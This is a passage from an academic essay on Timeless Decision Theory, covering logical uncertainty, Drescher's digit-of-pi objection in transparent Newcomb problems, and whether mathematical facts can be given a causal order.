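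For Yudkowsky, a decision diagram describes a limited reasoner's uncertainty, so Andy has made no mistake in his reasoning, just as someone who has never heard that gum protects the throat isn't irrational for not chewing it. This is a good defence of Andy's choice, but logical dependence still differs from causation. As Andy learns more about gum, his diagram should get closer to describing what gum does. His diagrams of logical dependence don't approach a final, correct one, because the dependence appears when he learns the link between two computations and vanishes when he learns their outputs. Yudkowsky acknowledged in the discussion of Drescher's post that the problem with logical uncertainty is that "if you analyze it enough, it goes away".

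Subjunctive dependence, the corresponding notion in FDT, does better because it requires two systems to compute the same function, whether or not anyone knows that they do. An agent still has to discover this relation before using it, but the agent's belief about it can now be right or wrong.

Another difficulty is that the agent must redraw its diagram as it learns more logic. Learning the value of an ordinary variable changes the probabilities but leaves the arrows in place. Proving that C and D always agree merges their nodes, and proving that part of a computation never affects the result removes an arrow. Deliberation largely involves inference, so an agent may change its diagram while using it. Suppose Andy at first sees no link between the predictor's computation and his own. Taking both boxes then seems better by $1,000. If he goes on to prove that the predictor runs his program,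 taking one box seems better by $999,000, so his choice may depend on when he stops thinking.

Yudkowsky himself considers causal diagrams poorly suited to uncertainty about proofs. Someone who knows that it has rained may still be unsure whether the pavement is slippery, and learning that the pavement is wet would tell them more. But if three statements form a proof, with each implying the next, then knowing the first settles the third, and learning the second adds nothing. He left the search for a better representation outside the scope of his paper.

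The agent can put some of its uncertainty about the arrows into the diagram. In Yudkowsky's version of the gum problem, carriers and non-carriers run different computations, and the variable for the gene determines which one a person's act depends on. This works when an agent is unsure which program a brain or machine is running. It helps less when the agent knows both programs but is unsure whether they are equivalent, because their equivalence is another logical question. A more general reply is that scientists also act on their best causal diagrams while continuing to revise them. An agent can do the same when it runs out of time, but the theory should then explain how long the agent ought to think.

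An agent may also learn its own output while deliberating. If it becomes certain that it will take one box before it has evaluated taking both, it is in Clara's position and cannot suppose the alternative without contradicting itself. Yudkowsky replies that an agent who can guess its decision does not know it "as a logical fact" if there is the slightest possibility that further thought will change it. A commenter on Drescher's post similarly argued that an intention is unreliable evidence of what an agent will do if the agent may still revise it.

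Mathematically, the agent can evaluate an option if it gives that option any nonzero probability. If it gives "both boxes" a probability of one in a million, it can still calculate how likely box B is to be full given that it takes both boxes. After it has returned an answer, it has no more options to evaluate.

Causal agents have the opposite problem, because they need to know their decision in advance. In Yudkowsky's example, the predictor has filled box B in 63 of 100 games, so a causal player who has not yet considered what he will do gives it a 63% chance of being full. He can press a third button, which takes both boxes and places a $100 bet that pays $500 if box B is full. The bet seems to be worth 0.63 × $500 − $100, or $215, so he presses the button. But the predictor expected him to take both boxes and left box B empty, so he loses the $100. He would have avoided the bet if he had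 known that he was going to take both boxes.

TDT requires an agent to be uncertain about its own decision, which is less natural for an agent that understands its own theory. A player who has read Yudkowsky's paper knows that TDT takes one box, but must treat this as slightly uncertain to evaluate taking both. People can honestly admit such doubts about themselves, but a short program may be able to prove what it will return before returning it.

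### Models of limited logical knowledge

TDT therefore needs a theory of K that lets an agent know the link between two computations without knowing their outputs, and that describes how the agent's knowledge should change as it thinks. Philosophers and economists worked on limited reasoners long before TDT. In the standard model of belief, a person believes whatever is true in every world they haven't ruled out. If the laws of logic hold in all of those worlds, the person believes every logical consequence of their beliefs. Cresswell in 1970 and Jaakko Hintikka in 1975 defended adding worlds where those laws fail, and the economist Barton Lipman studied the problem in decision theory in 1999.

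The pupils fit this model well. Anna has four worlds open, one for each combination of results, while Ben has two and Clara has one. It is hard to decide which impossible worlds to allow. If we allow all of them, Ben might leave open a world in which it is sunny and windy but not sunny. Excluding every world that breaks an obvious rule of inference would bring back full omniscience, by an argument that Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, apply to degrees of confidence.

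Let *q*(A) be a person's confidence in A. It respects an inference from A to B if *q*(A) ≤ *q*(B). Now take a proof whose steps run from A₁ to Aₙ. If the person respects every step, then

*q*(A₁) ≤ *q*(A₂) ≤ … ≤ *q*(Aₙ),

and so *q*(A₁) ≤ *q*(Aₙ), however hard the proof was to find. Many surprising theorems follow from their axioms by steps that are each obvious, so nobody can respect all the obvious inferences without respecting some that are far from obvious.

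This argument also creates a problem for Yudkowsky's distinction. A world in which 339 × 679 is 230,118 breaks an obvious rule at some step of the long multiplication, and Ben can leave it open only because he has not checked that step. Many contradictions that an agent legitimately ignores would be easy to see if it looked, so "visibly impossible" must mean that the agent has noticed the contradiction. An agent could then keep a world open by not looking, unless the theory also specifies what the agent ought to check.

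Elga and Rayo divide a person's beliefs into fragments. In their example, Professor Moriarty will explode a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic puzzle within seconds, but Moriarty has accidentally left the solution on a note within Watson's reach. Watson should obviously look at the note. But standard decision theory treats him as certain of every logical truth, so looking would be wasted effort. Elga and Rayo instead give him several probability functions, each for a different type of choice situation. Each function is coherent, but needs to include only the logical information that is obvious about the sentences he is attending to. He maximises expected utility using the function for the situation he is in.

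Thinking makes more logical information available. Moriarty offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a complicated sentence is true. The sentence has three parts:

- it is sunny and not windy, or it is sunny;
- it is not both windy and sunny;
- it is sunny and windy, or it is windy.

At first, Watson thinks the sentence might well be true, and the bet is attractive at any probability above 5%. He then considers the sentence piece by piece. The first part is true exactly when it is sunny, the middle part exactly when it is not both sunny and windy, and the last part exactly when it is windy. After each step he updates all his probability functions on what he has noticed, until they give the sentence a probability of zero and he declines the bet.

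Elga and Rayo treat the choice of what to think about next as an action with its own drawbacks and benefits. This offers a way to decide when an agent should stop revising its diagram. They acknowledge that it could lead to a regress, because deciding how long to deliberate itself takes deliberation.

In *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, Bjerring and Tang (2023) argue that a person is still logically omniscient within each fragment. Suppose a person knows, within one fragment, some premises and the general rules needed to derive a conclusion from them. The premises and rules are true in every world that the fragment leaves open. Those worlds are logically consistent and complete, so the first sentence that follows by the rules is also true in all of them. The same reasoning applies to each later sentence in the derivation, including the conclusion, however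 long the derivation is.

Elga and Rayo could answer that a person may know how a rule applies to the sentences being considered without knowing the rule in general. Bjerring and Tang reply that first-year logic students do know general rules, and that a model of ordinary reasoners should allow for this. A defender could also split the mind so finely that no fragment contains both the premises and the rules, but a person with such a mind might fail to draw even trivial conclusions. Bjerring and Tang conclude that researchers have good reason to keep developing alternatives, including impossible worlds.

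Their criticism doesn't show that Elga and Rayo's formal model is inconsistent, since that model guarantees logical information only about the sentences a person is attending to. The criticism is more serious for TDT. Ben knows the general rules of multiplication. If those rules belong to the same fragment as the numbers 339 and 679, that fragment already determines the product, and he has no dependence left to find. To find one, he would have to deliberate in a fragment that lacked the rules.

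It is also hard to represent what Ben supposes using fragmentation. Elga and Rayo use only possible worlds, and no false statement of pure mathematics holds in any of them. They represent Watson's logical ignorance as uncertainty about how expressions such as "and" and "or" behave. If Ben's ignorance were of this kind, supposing that C returns 230,118 would mean supposing that some of the symbols behave unusually. It is unclear why that should change what a calculator displays or how much money a predictor puts in a box.

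*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, instead describes an algorithm that gives every mathematical sentence a price between 0 and 1, and revises the prices each day while a separate process keeps adding to a list of proved sentences. A share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true, so its price works as a probability. The algorithm is a *logical inductor* if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited loss.

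Garrabrant and colleagues construct such an algorithm and show that if an efficient program can generate a sequence of provable sentences, the algorithm learns to price them close to 1, even when their proofs take far longer to find. If no efficient strategy can find a pattern in a sequence of digits, it learns to price each possible digit at about 10%. Like Ben, it can therefore assign a probability near 1 to two computations agreeing while remaining uncertain about what either returns. This gives a principled way to calculate the probabilities that Yudkowsky had left to a human mathematician.

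These guarantees concern the long run, however, so the prices may not be sensible when an agent has to choose. The algorithm is also far too slow to use in practice. Even perfectly sensible prices would give an agent only the probability of one output given another. These probabilities do not show whether two outputs are linked by a shared program or by some other known fact. For example, if an agent learns that exactly one of two unrelated computations returns "yes", supposing that one returns "no" implies that the other returns "yes".

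## A choice that seems to control a digit of pi

Yudkowsky's definition of dependence lets an agent use any fact it has accepted, however it learned that fact. In *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, Drescher objects that some of these facts might have been different if the agent had chosen differently. An agent that reasons from them can conclude that its choice controls a digit of pi.

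### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Drescher starts from a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The small box holds $1,000, and the player can see whether the large one holds $1,000,000 or nothing. Under the rules in Drescher's 2006 book *Good and Real*, the Predictor first simulates what the player would do on seeing $1,000,000 in the large box. It then fills the real large box if and only if the simulated player takes only the large box.

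The Predictor predicts only what the player would do on seeing the large box full. One reader of Drescher's post thought this made the problem incoherent, since a contrary player might take one box on finding the large box empty and both on finding it full. Under Drescher's rules, such a player finds the large box empty. Another reader thought the simulation could never finish, because the decision depends on the contents of the box and the contents depend on the simulated decision. Drescher replied that the simulation starts by assuming a full box, so the Predictor can run it before deciding what to put in the real one.

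Once the money is visible, causal and evidential decision theory both recommend taking the two boxes. The player can't change the contents and already knows them, so taking one box would give no new evidence about them. But players who follow this advice never see the million. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who taught the original problem to undergraduates, found that few of the students who took one box were evidential theorists. Many of these one-boxers agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning also supported taking one box when both are transparent.

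TDT can reach the same answer. The contents of the large box depend on the simulation, which runs the player's own decision computation. If the player sets the output to "both boxes" and recomputes, the large box is empty in the imagined world, although the player is looking at a full one. The player then compares $1,000,000 for taking only the large box with $1,000 for taking both.

Yudkowsky's definition doesn't quite fit this case, because it doesn't apply to outputs the agent has already ruled out. A player who completely trusts the Predictor can infer from the full box that the simulated player took only that box, and therefore that they will too, so they can rule out "both boxes" as impossible. Drescher's digit of pi removes the player's certainty about their choice.

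### Adding the digit of pi

In Drescher's version, the Predictor has two modules. Module D simulates the player and returns "true" if the player would take only the large box on seeing $1,000,000 in it. Module E returns "true" if a particular digit of pi is zero. The Predictor picks the digit's position at random and tells the player the position, but it is so far into the expansion of pi that the player can only give zero a 10% chance. The Predictor fills the large box if and only if exactly one of D and E is true (D xor E).

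| On seeing $1,000,000, the player would | Digit is zero (E true) | Digit is not zero (E false) |
|---|---|---|
| take only the large box (D true) | large box empty | large box full |
| take both boxes (D false) | large box full | large box empty |

The player looks and sees $1,000,000. If C is the decision computation that the player now runs, the player can reason as follows.

1. D simulates C, so D is true if C returns "one box" and false if C returns "both boxes".
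2. The large box is full, so exactly one of D and E is true.
3. Suppose that C returns "both boxes". Then D is false, so E is true and the digit is zero.
4. Suppose that C returns "one box". Then D is true, so E is false and the digit is not zero.

Before making either supposition, the player didn't know whether the digit was zero. Each supposition settles the question, and the player has not ruled out either output. E therefore depends on C under the definition, and each output of C fixes the output of E exactly. When TDT sets C, it has to change E to match.

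Drescher supposes that the player badly wants the digit to be zero. If the wish is strong enough, TDT recommends taking both boxes to make it come true. Drescher calls this the wrong decision, because "I have no choice about the specified digit of pi".

TDT also goes wrong if the player cares only about money. Since E changes along with C, exactly one of D and E is true in each imagined world, so the large box is full in both. Taking both boxes then seems to be worth $1,001,000 and taking one $1,000,000. TDT therefore takes both boxes, as a causal decision theorist would, because it treats a digit of pi as adjustable.

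### What each policy pays

The cost of this choice is clearer if we compare the players' policies (their rules for what to do for each thing they might see) before anyone looks at the boxes. We assume the player takes both boxes whenever the large one is empty, since leaving the $1,000 gains nothing.

| On seeing $1,000,000 | Digit is zero (10%) | Digit is not zero (90%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
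| take only the large box | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $900,100 |
| take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $101,000 |

The averages are 0.1 × $1,000 + 0.9 × $1,000,000 for the first policy and 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 for the second. In the post's discussion, Wei Dai represented the player's wish as a bonus of a billion dollars whenever the digit is zero. This adds $100,000,000 to both averages, so taking one box is still better by $799,100. In the faulty reasoning, the whole billion counts as a gain from taking both boxes.

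Drescher imagines many players, each assigned a different digit of pi. Out of 1,000 players who would take one box on seeing the money, about 100 have a zero digit and the other 900 get the million. Out of 1,000 who would take both, about 100 also have a zero digit, but only those 100 find the large box full. The policy makes no difference to how many digits are zero.

A reader objected that the player has already seen the money. Every two-boxer who sees a full box has a zero digit and leaves with $1,001,000, more than anyone else, so the reader asked why the player shouldn't take both boxes too. In the ordinary transparent version, no two-boxer wins that much. Drescher answered that the argument fails if the large box would probably have been empty had the player chosen to take both. Zeros are common among the two-boxers who see the money because most of the others found an empty box.

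This answer won't persuade causal theorists, who also take both boxes in the ordinary transparent version, and Drescher declined to reopen that debate. But causal theorists take both boxes for the extra $1,000 and don't expect to affect pi. People who disagree about Newcomb's problem can still agree that nobody chooses the digit, so the objection to the definition is more secure than the verdict on the boxes.

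### The faulty inference

The four steps are sound as reasoning about what to believe. Someone who learned that the player would take both boxes after seeing a full box could correctly conclude that the digit was zero. The mistake is to evaluate a different choice while holding fixed the fact that exactly one of D and E is true. The player knows this fact only from seeing a full box, and the contents of the box depend on D. If the digit were the same but C had given the opposite output, the box would have been empty.

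The sprinkler diagram contains the same trap. When the pavement is wet, a sprinkler that is off is evidence of rain, but turning it off would not have made it rain. In Drescher's example, D and E play the parts of the sprinkler and the rain, and the full box plays the part of the wet pavement:

- P(E is true | C = "both boxes", large box full) = 1
- P(E is true | do(C = "both boxes")) = 0.1

The first line is correct as a statement of belief, but TDT needs the second line to evaluate a choice. Yudkowsky's definition gives the first line because it counts whatever the agent can infer. A commenter traced the error to an inference that runs from the decision (a logical fact) to the money (a physical fact), then backwards along an arrow to the digit (another logical fact).

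Another reader thought the dispute was about the word "dependent". The reader pointed out that by Yudkowsky's definition, the acidity of water "depends" on a litmus test, since the result lets us infer the acidity. Drescher replied that he was using the word in its technical sense. TDT changes everything that the definition counts as dependent, so a definition that includes too much produces bad decisions.

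Stuart Armstrong's *Omega's subcontracting to Alpha* (2010) simplifies the example and avoids the dispute over transparent boxes. A friend, Alpha, has sent the player an envelope that contains £1,000,000 or nothing, depending on a coin toss or on whether a remote digit of pi is odd or even. Before the player opens it, a perfectly reliable predictor offers them £10 and truthfully states that it predicted they would refuse the £10 if and only if the envelope contains the million. The player keeps the envelope either way.

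Some readers wanted to refuse, because everyone who hears this offer and refuses it finds £1,000,000. Others answered that refusing only changes when the predictor can make the offer. If the predictor appears whenever its statement would be true, people who accept get £1,000,000 half the time and £10 the other half, averaging £500,005. People who refuse get £1,000,000 half the time and nothing the other half, averaging £500,000. One respondent, apparently Yudkowsky, accepts the £10, reasoning that a person who refused would have heard a different statement while the digit stayed the same. He admits that he "can't quite say how to compute this formally".

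Under this definition, TDT's recommendation in Armstrong's case depends on how Alpha filled the envelope, even though the player has the same information and the same prospects either way. If Alpha tossed a coin, the player takes the £10, because a coin toss isn't a computation and TDT has no arrow from the player's choice to the coin. If Alpha used a digit of pi, the player can use the predictor's statement to infer the digit from the choice, so a player following TDT refuses the £10 to put a million in the envelope.

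The *termite dilemma*, also discussed on LessWrong, concerns a physical fact. An honest predictor writes to the owner of a building that exactly one of two things is true: the owner will pay the predictor $1,000, or the building already has termites, which would cost $1,000,000 to control. An evidential theorist pays, because paying is evidence that the building has no termites. Causal decision theory and FDT recommend not paying. Under Yudkowsky's 2009 definition, TDT makes the evidential theorist's mistake whenever the fact in question is mathematical.

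### Separating observation from proof

Yudkowsky accepted that Drescher had found an unfinished part of the theory. He considered a graph showing which mathematical facts make others true, but thought it more promising to have an agent treat what it learns by mathematical reasoning differently from what it learns by observing a physical thing. The player learned by looking at a box that exactly one of D and E is true, so this fact belongs in the causal diagram as an effect of D and E.

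In the repaired diagram, a logical link connects C to D because D simulates C. The other connections are ordinary causal arrows:

- D → the Predictor's simulation → contents of the large box
- E → the Predictor's calculation of the digit → contents of the large box

If the player sets C to "both boxes", D becomes false. Nothing leads from D to E, so E does not change, and the player recomputes the contents of the box. If E keeps its original 10% probability, the box has a 10% chance of being full, and the values are the same as in the table of policies, $900,100 for one box and $101,000 for both.

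Yudkowsky describes this as a diagram with two layers. The lower layer represents the agent's mathematical uncertainty, and inferences there run in both directions, since if A implies B, then not-B implies not-A. The upper layer is physical, and its arrows run only one way. To evaluate a choice, the agent supposes an output for C, draws the mathematical conclusions, and then follows their physical effects. Anything the agent has learned by observing an effect of its own choice stays in the physical layer, so the agent can't use it as a premise in the mathematical one.

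He also suggested a more general principle, that a decision computation controls some other fact only if the correlation between them arises "in a way that doesn't involve anyone already computing" the decision. Once a run of the computation has finished, the agent should treat its result as a physical event with physical effects. Without this restriction, Yudkowsky warns, the decision would seem to control the price of fish and the weather "via the magic of xor". Suppose that someone simulates the player, looks out of the window, and announces that either the player will take one box or it is raining, but not both. A player who held the announcement fixed would conclude that taking one box prevents rain.

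Yudkowsky tested the principle on a prisoner's dilemma. A reliable predictor tells the player that Agent X makes the same choice as the player, having worked out what each would do. Agent X is a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it. Under the original definition, supposing that the player cooperates implies that X cooperates too. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating then seems to be worth $1,000,000 and defecting $1,000, so TDT cooperates.

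In the repaired diagram, the player's choice and the writing on the paper are separate parents of the predictor's finding that they match. Changing the choice changes the finding but not the writing, so the player defects. If the player had proved the match from the code of two programs alone, the match would belong in the mathematical layer, and the player would cooperate.

Some readers defended cooperation. One argued that once the player knows the choices will match, it doesn't matter why, since the only remaining outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Another commenter compared this to hearing that your answer will equal a certain digit of pi, which doesn't let you choose the digit. The comparison is good, and the first argument would also imply that a player can control the digit in Drescher's example.

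The defenders have a better argument if the player doesn't know what X is. If X is a piece of paper, defecting earns $1,000 more whatever is written on it. If X runs the player's own computation, cooperating earns $999,000 more. A player who assigns probability *p* to the second possibility should cooperate when *p* × $999,000 exceeds (1 − *p*) × $1,000, which is true for any *p* above 0.1%. Yudkowsky's verdict depends on his stipulation that X is a piece of paper, and a player who heard only that the choices matched would usually do better to cooperate.

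### Drescher's replies

Drescher doubted that observation and proof are different enough to support the repair. Suppose someone gives a conjecture to an automatic theorem prover, which reports that the conjecture is true. The person has learned a mathematical fact by reading a screen. If this counts as observation, TDT can't use the fact to find dependences, and Drescher expected that restriction to lead to even worse errors. He therefore assumed that reading the report must count as mathematical reasoning.

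But then the Predictor can present the contents of the box in the same way. Let U be a complete program for the universe, including its physical laws and starting conditions. The Predictor simulates enough of U to establish that it leads to $1,000,000 in the large box, and includes this result in the player's briefing. The player can then rely on a mathematical fact about a program without looking in the box. This fact and the fact that D simulates C together imply that the digit is zero if the player takes both boxes. Drescher added that we could regard the universe as a computer working out the consequences of U, in which case every observation is also the result of a calculation.

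This objection is decisive against sorting facts by whether the agent saw them or proved them, but weaker against Yudkowsky's general principle, which concerns where the correlation came from. The Predictor could establish the contents of the box only by running the part of U that contains D, so someone had already computed the decision. A theorem prover that shows two programs are equivalent without running either satisfies the principle. The player should therefore trust the prover's result but not the briefing, even if both appear on the same screen.

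An agent can apply this principle only if it knows how a result was obtained. A player who receives a printed theorem may not know whether its author ran the player's decision computation or found a short proof. The principle also needs a definition of computing the decision, since a predictor might deduce the output without going through the player's steps. The agent can at least usually check physical separation.

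Drescher's other reply concerns circularity. Yudkowsky's rule applies to physical facts that depend on the agent's decision, and Drescher asked in what sense they depend on it. The original definition covers dependence between computations, so it can't be used to determine when a box depends on a computation. The arrows in the diagram can't be used either, because the agent needs to know what depends on what before drawing them.

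A commenter proposed ordering the agent's steps so that none requires an arrow it has not already drawn, which removes some of the circularity. The agent would first use only mathematical proofs to find which computations its own output determines. It would then add these to the diagram and follow their physical effects forward, never using a physical fact to infer one logical fact from another. In Drescher's example, the agent first finds the link between C and D, then draws the arrows from D and E to the box, and only then considers what it has seen.

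The procedure still assumes that the agent can recognise its own computation in other machines. If the Predictor ran an equivalent program that the player didn't recognise, the player would see no reason to exclude the result from the mathematical layer. If the player later discovered the equivalence, they could wrongly use the result as a premise unless they remembered where it came from.

Yudkowsky conceded that his rule "does admittedly look a bit ad-hoc", but pointed out that it also solves the case of the paper marked "Defect", which he hadn't had in mind when he devised it. Later in the exchange, he restated the rule as an instruction about which mathematical knowledge to keep in the causal diagram, and said he could only hope it was a special case of something more elegant. Drescher asked him to write out the whole revised theory in one place, with every sense of "dependence" defined.

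### How probable is the digit?

The rule stops E from changing when the agent changes C, but it doesn't determine what probability E should have to begin with. The full box is evidence about the digit, and how the player should interpret it depends on what they expect to do. Let *q* be the probability that the player, before taking the full box into account, gives to taking only the large box on seeing the money. After seeing it, the probability that the digit is zero is

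0.1 × (1 − *q*) / [0.1 × (1 − *q*) + 0.9 × *q*].

A player who is evenly divided has a *q* of 50%, and the formula gives 10%, as before. If the player then holds E at 10% and changes C, taking one box is worth far more. But a player who is 95% sure of taking both boxes has a *q* of 5%, and the formula gives a 68% probability that the digit is zero. With E held at that value, taking both boxes is worth about $680,000 and taking only one about $322,000, so the player takes both, as expected. The better choice switches at a *q* of roughly 10%, so players with the same diagram and payoffs can choose differently because they started with different expectations about themselves.

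A commenter on *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* devised a game that counts against the obvious remedy of ignoring the box and keeping E at 10%, because ignoring a similar clue in the game greatly reduces the expected payout. The player chooses a number C from 0 to 2, which a perfect predictor has predicted as D. A hidden computation has an output E, also from 0 to 2, and a display shows the remainder when E − D is divided by 3. The payout is 1, 10 or 100 if the remainder when E + C is divided by 3 is 0, 1 or 2, respectively.

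Suppose the display shows 0, so E and D are equal. A player who expects to choose 1 infers that E is 1, and with E fixed at 1, choosing 1 pays 100. A player who expects to choose 0 infers that E is 0 and finds that 2 would pay more, while one who expects to choose 2 infers that E is 2 and finds that 0 would pay more. Only a player who expects to choose 1 has no reason to switch. The same reasoning for the other displays gives a rule: add 1 to the number displayed, starting again from 0 after 2. Players who follow it receive 100 every time. A player who refuses to infer anything about E from the display has no reason to prefer any of the three numbers and averages 37.

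In another case Yudkowsky described, the player must pick red or green, and hears that a simulation of them, given the same information, picked the wrong colour and was shot. Whichever colour the player expects to pick, they infer that the other is correct and want to switch, so no plan is stable. Yudkowsky thought the problem was unsolvable and ought to remain so, in the sense that the player loses either way, although he was not sure how to reconcile this with TDT. Drescher thought the two colours were equally bad on the available information, and that the player might as well toss a coin.

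The separate arrows to the box therefore correctly prevent a choice from changing a digit of pi, but they don't settle whether the agent should use the contents of the box as evidence about the digit before choosing. A player who uses the evidence in Drescher's example can reason their way to taking both boxes, and ignoring it in the game with the display costs a player an average of 63. An agent that evaluates whole policies from before the observation doesn't have to decide whether to use the evidence. It gives the digit its original 10% probability and takes one box, and it also finds the rule that always pays 100.

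## Whether mathematical facts have a causal order

In the exchange published in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, Yudkowsky had suggested another way to stop a choice from changing a digit of pi: construct a directed graph that shows which mathematical facts make others true. An agent could then set the output of its decision computation and follow the arrows to the facts that depend on it, just as it would follow a causal arrow from rain to wet pavement.

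In Drescher's example, the large box is full if exactly one of D (the simulated player takes one box) and E (the digit is zero) is true. If we call this condition X, the graph would have two arrows, D → X and E → X. Setting D would correctly change X and leave E unchanged. It also wouldn't matter whether the player learned X by looking in a box or reading a proof, so the agent would not have to separate observation from mathematical reasoning.

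However, any two of these facts determine the third:

- X = D xor E
- E = D xor X
- D = E xor X

Nothing in the equations makes D and E the sources of X. Yudkowsky admitted that the intuition behind the arrows "isn't quite nailed down", because D is as constant as E and X, and changing any one of them makes the model equally inconsistent.

A causal diagram needs more than equations. Its arrows must have directions and must not form a loop. It must also be possible to replace the rule for one variable without changing the rules for the others.

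### Direction and loops

Yudkowsky compared logic with a burglar alarm that earthquakes set off. We can infer either event from the other, but only the earthquake is a cause. Classical logic also allows inference in both directions, but it doesn't mark either statement as the cause. "If not A, then B", "if not B, then A" and "A or B" are three ways of writing the same claim, so we can always reverse an arrow that stands for implication by negating the statements at both ends.

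This symmetry doesn't by itself rule out a causal order, since people also reason backwards from physical effects to their causes. In the alarm example, the direction comes from something other than inference: shaking the house sets off the alarm, but setting off the alarm doesn't shake the house. A defender of the mathematical graph has to say what supplies the direction between theorems.

*Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (Miao, 2023) defines causation as a mathematical function from causes to effects. Miao explains the direction of causation by the fact that many functions can't be reversed. In y = x², for example, 3 and −3 both give 9, so x determines y but y doesn't determine x.

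The idea gives some mathematical facts an order. It would put a product before its last digit, because the product determines the digit but many products share that digit. But anyone doing long multiplication works in the opposite order, finding the last digit before the rest of the product. For 678 × 987, they begin with 8 × 7 = 56 and write down the 6, which is how the observer of the two calculators could have ruled out 669168. Miao's asymmetry doesn't help with X at all, because anyone who knows E can recover D from X.

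A commenter on Drescher's post objected that a graph of entailments would be highly cyclic, and infinite for most interesting theories. Any two theorems that imply each other form a loop. Miao uses the equations A = B + 1 and B = A + 1, which no numbers satisfy, to show why causal modellers exclude loops. Loops between equivalent theorems have too many solutions instead. If the only rules are A = B and B = A, any number works as long as A and B are equal, so the diagram doesn't determine an answer.

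Another LessWrong contributor pointed out that a loop of implications collapses into a single node, because all the statements in it are equivalent. This is Yudkowsky's merging rule, and it removes the loop without ordering its members. Mathematics is infinite, but an agent only needs a finite part of it, which it has to choose carefully. If it leaves out a fact that two others depend on, those two will wrongly appear independent, as the sums in Mongolia and on Neptune do when the number in the envelopes is left out.

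Drescher asked what would make the graph acyclic, and suggested applying Pearl's methods to the agent's probabilities for various mathematical facts. An acyclic graph is always available this way, since we can list the facts in any order and make each depend on those before it. Three facts can be listed in six orders, but the probabilities sometimes favour one direction. Suppose that before looking at the box, a player is 80% sure of taking one box and gives the digit a 10% chance of being zero.

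- D and E are independent.
- X has a 90% probability if D is true and 10% if D is false.
- X has a 20% probability if E is true and 80% if E is false.

The only diagram with two arrows that fits these figures is the one Yudkowsky wanted, with both arrows pointing to X. But the direction comes from the player's ignorance. If the player is evenly divided about what to do, X and E are also independent, and a diagram with arrows from X and E to D fits just as well. Once the player has seen the full box, D and E are perfectly correlated, and the probabilities no longer determine the direction of the arrows.

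### Changing one result and keeping the rest

The same commenter also doubted that anyone could define interventions on a graph of theorems. Wetting the pavement with a bucket doesn't change the rule that makes wet pavement slippery. In arithmetic, the same few rules produce every result, so changing one result would mean changing the rules that produce the others.

The sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 shows why it is difficult to put mathematical facts in a causal order. A loop adds the numbers one at a time and keeps a running total, while Gauss's formula multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. Both return 5050. We can test whether either output is a cause of the other by interfering with each calculation and seeing what changes.

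| Change | Loop returns | Formula returns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5050 | 5050 |
| Set the loop's total after 50 terms to 1,276 instead of 1,275 | 5051 | 5050 |
| Set the formula's 100 × 101 to 10,102 instead of 10,100 | 5050 | 5051 |
| Set a node shared by both outputs to 5051 | 5051 | 5051 |

By this test, neither output is upstream of the other. The number 100, which both procedures use, can't be the common cause that explains their agreement, just as the known inputs couldn't explain why the two calculators agree. The diagram needs a shared node for the unknown sum, and this node doesn't put either procedure before the other.

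TDT still needs a causal direction. If a player's decision computation works like the loop and a predictor uses a shortcut like the formula, the shortcut's output must be downstream of the player's. If they swap methods, the arrow must point the other way. In a prisoner's dilemma between a player who uses the loop and one who uses the formula, TDT would need both arrows at once.

Yudkowsky similarly wrote that if the agent's decision C implies a decision elsewhere, the other decision also implies C, but the agent is "controlling/evaluating" only C. The direction then depends on which agent is deliberating, so no single graph of mathematics could represent it. Merging the two outputs into one node avoids this conflict, but only when the agent can prove that they always agree.

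### Logical nodes without parents

TDT's worked diagrams avoid these problems because their logical arrows run only from a computation to physical things, such as displays and choices. No arrow connects one unknown computation to another or runs from a display back to a product, so no loop can form.

A LessWrong contributor who had expected a fuller theory complained that this was the trivial case. They had imagined a graph of interdependent computations where an agent could intervene on a node in the middle, cutting it off from the computations above while those below still changed. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* uses the language of such a graph when it says that the agent must not update the "logical parent" of its output, but must update its output's "logical-causal descendants". The post does not explain how to tell a logical parent from a logical descendant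 when both are computations.

Nodes can be left without parents only if they are independent of each other. Suppose a third calculator computes 1,356 × 987, which is twice 678 × 987. If the observer still gives the original product a 50% chance of being 669,186, the new product is equally likely to be 1,338,372 or 1,338,336. A diagram with two unconnected nodes gives a 25% chance to the pair 669,186 and 1,338,336, even though the second number isn't twice the first.

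The observer can merge these nodes because each product determines the other. But suppose the observer has many candidates for the original product, and the third machine reports only whether that product is divisible by 7. The two results are then neither independent nor equivalent, so the observer needs some way to connect them. Yudkowsky's diagrams work because he chose cases where one node is enough.

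Another objection is that even the arrow from a computation to a machine points the wrong way. A critic of FDT argued on LessWrong that a physical system's behaviour determines which mathematical function describes it, rather than the function determining the behaviour. When a programmer writes a program to square numbers, the function guides the result in a loose sense, but evolution produced the brain without reference to any function. A defender replied that the brain implements a decision procedure, which determines what the body does. The critic answered that a physical process moves the body, and that the function only summarises what this process would do with each input.

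The critic is right that a physical system determines which calculation it performs. But a calculator's wiring, like the gene that makes people chew gum, doesn't affect the result of that calculation. A diagram can represent both facts if the display's parents include both the wiring and the results of the calculations the calculator might perform. Yudkowsky suggested something like this to Drescher, with physical "gates" that determine which mathematical fact affects each calculator.

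The objection is more serious if a function is just a complete list of inputs and outputs. A player who takes both boxes then matches a different list from one who takes only box B, so imagining the other choice means imagining a different function rather than the same function with a different output. The objection is weaker against TDT than against FDT, because TDT specifies a computation by its steps as well as its result.

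### Where an order might come from

The most concrete source of order is the sequence of steps in a computation. The loop computes each running total from the previous one, never from a later one, and we can change a total and recompute those that follow. If a predictor's program calls the player's program as a subroutine, the player's output comes before the prediction. TDT can then draw the arrow it needs from the output to the prediction, and the arrow's direction doesn't depend on who is deliberating.

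But this order depends on the program. Another program could start at 5050, subtract 100, then 99, and pass through the same totals in reverse. The order of steps also doesn't link programs that share no steps, such as the loop and the formula. And if the player's program and the predictor's program simulate each other, each needs the other's output before it can finish, so neither output comes first.

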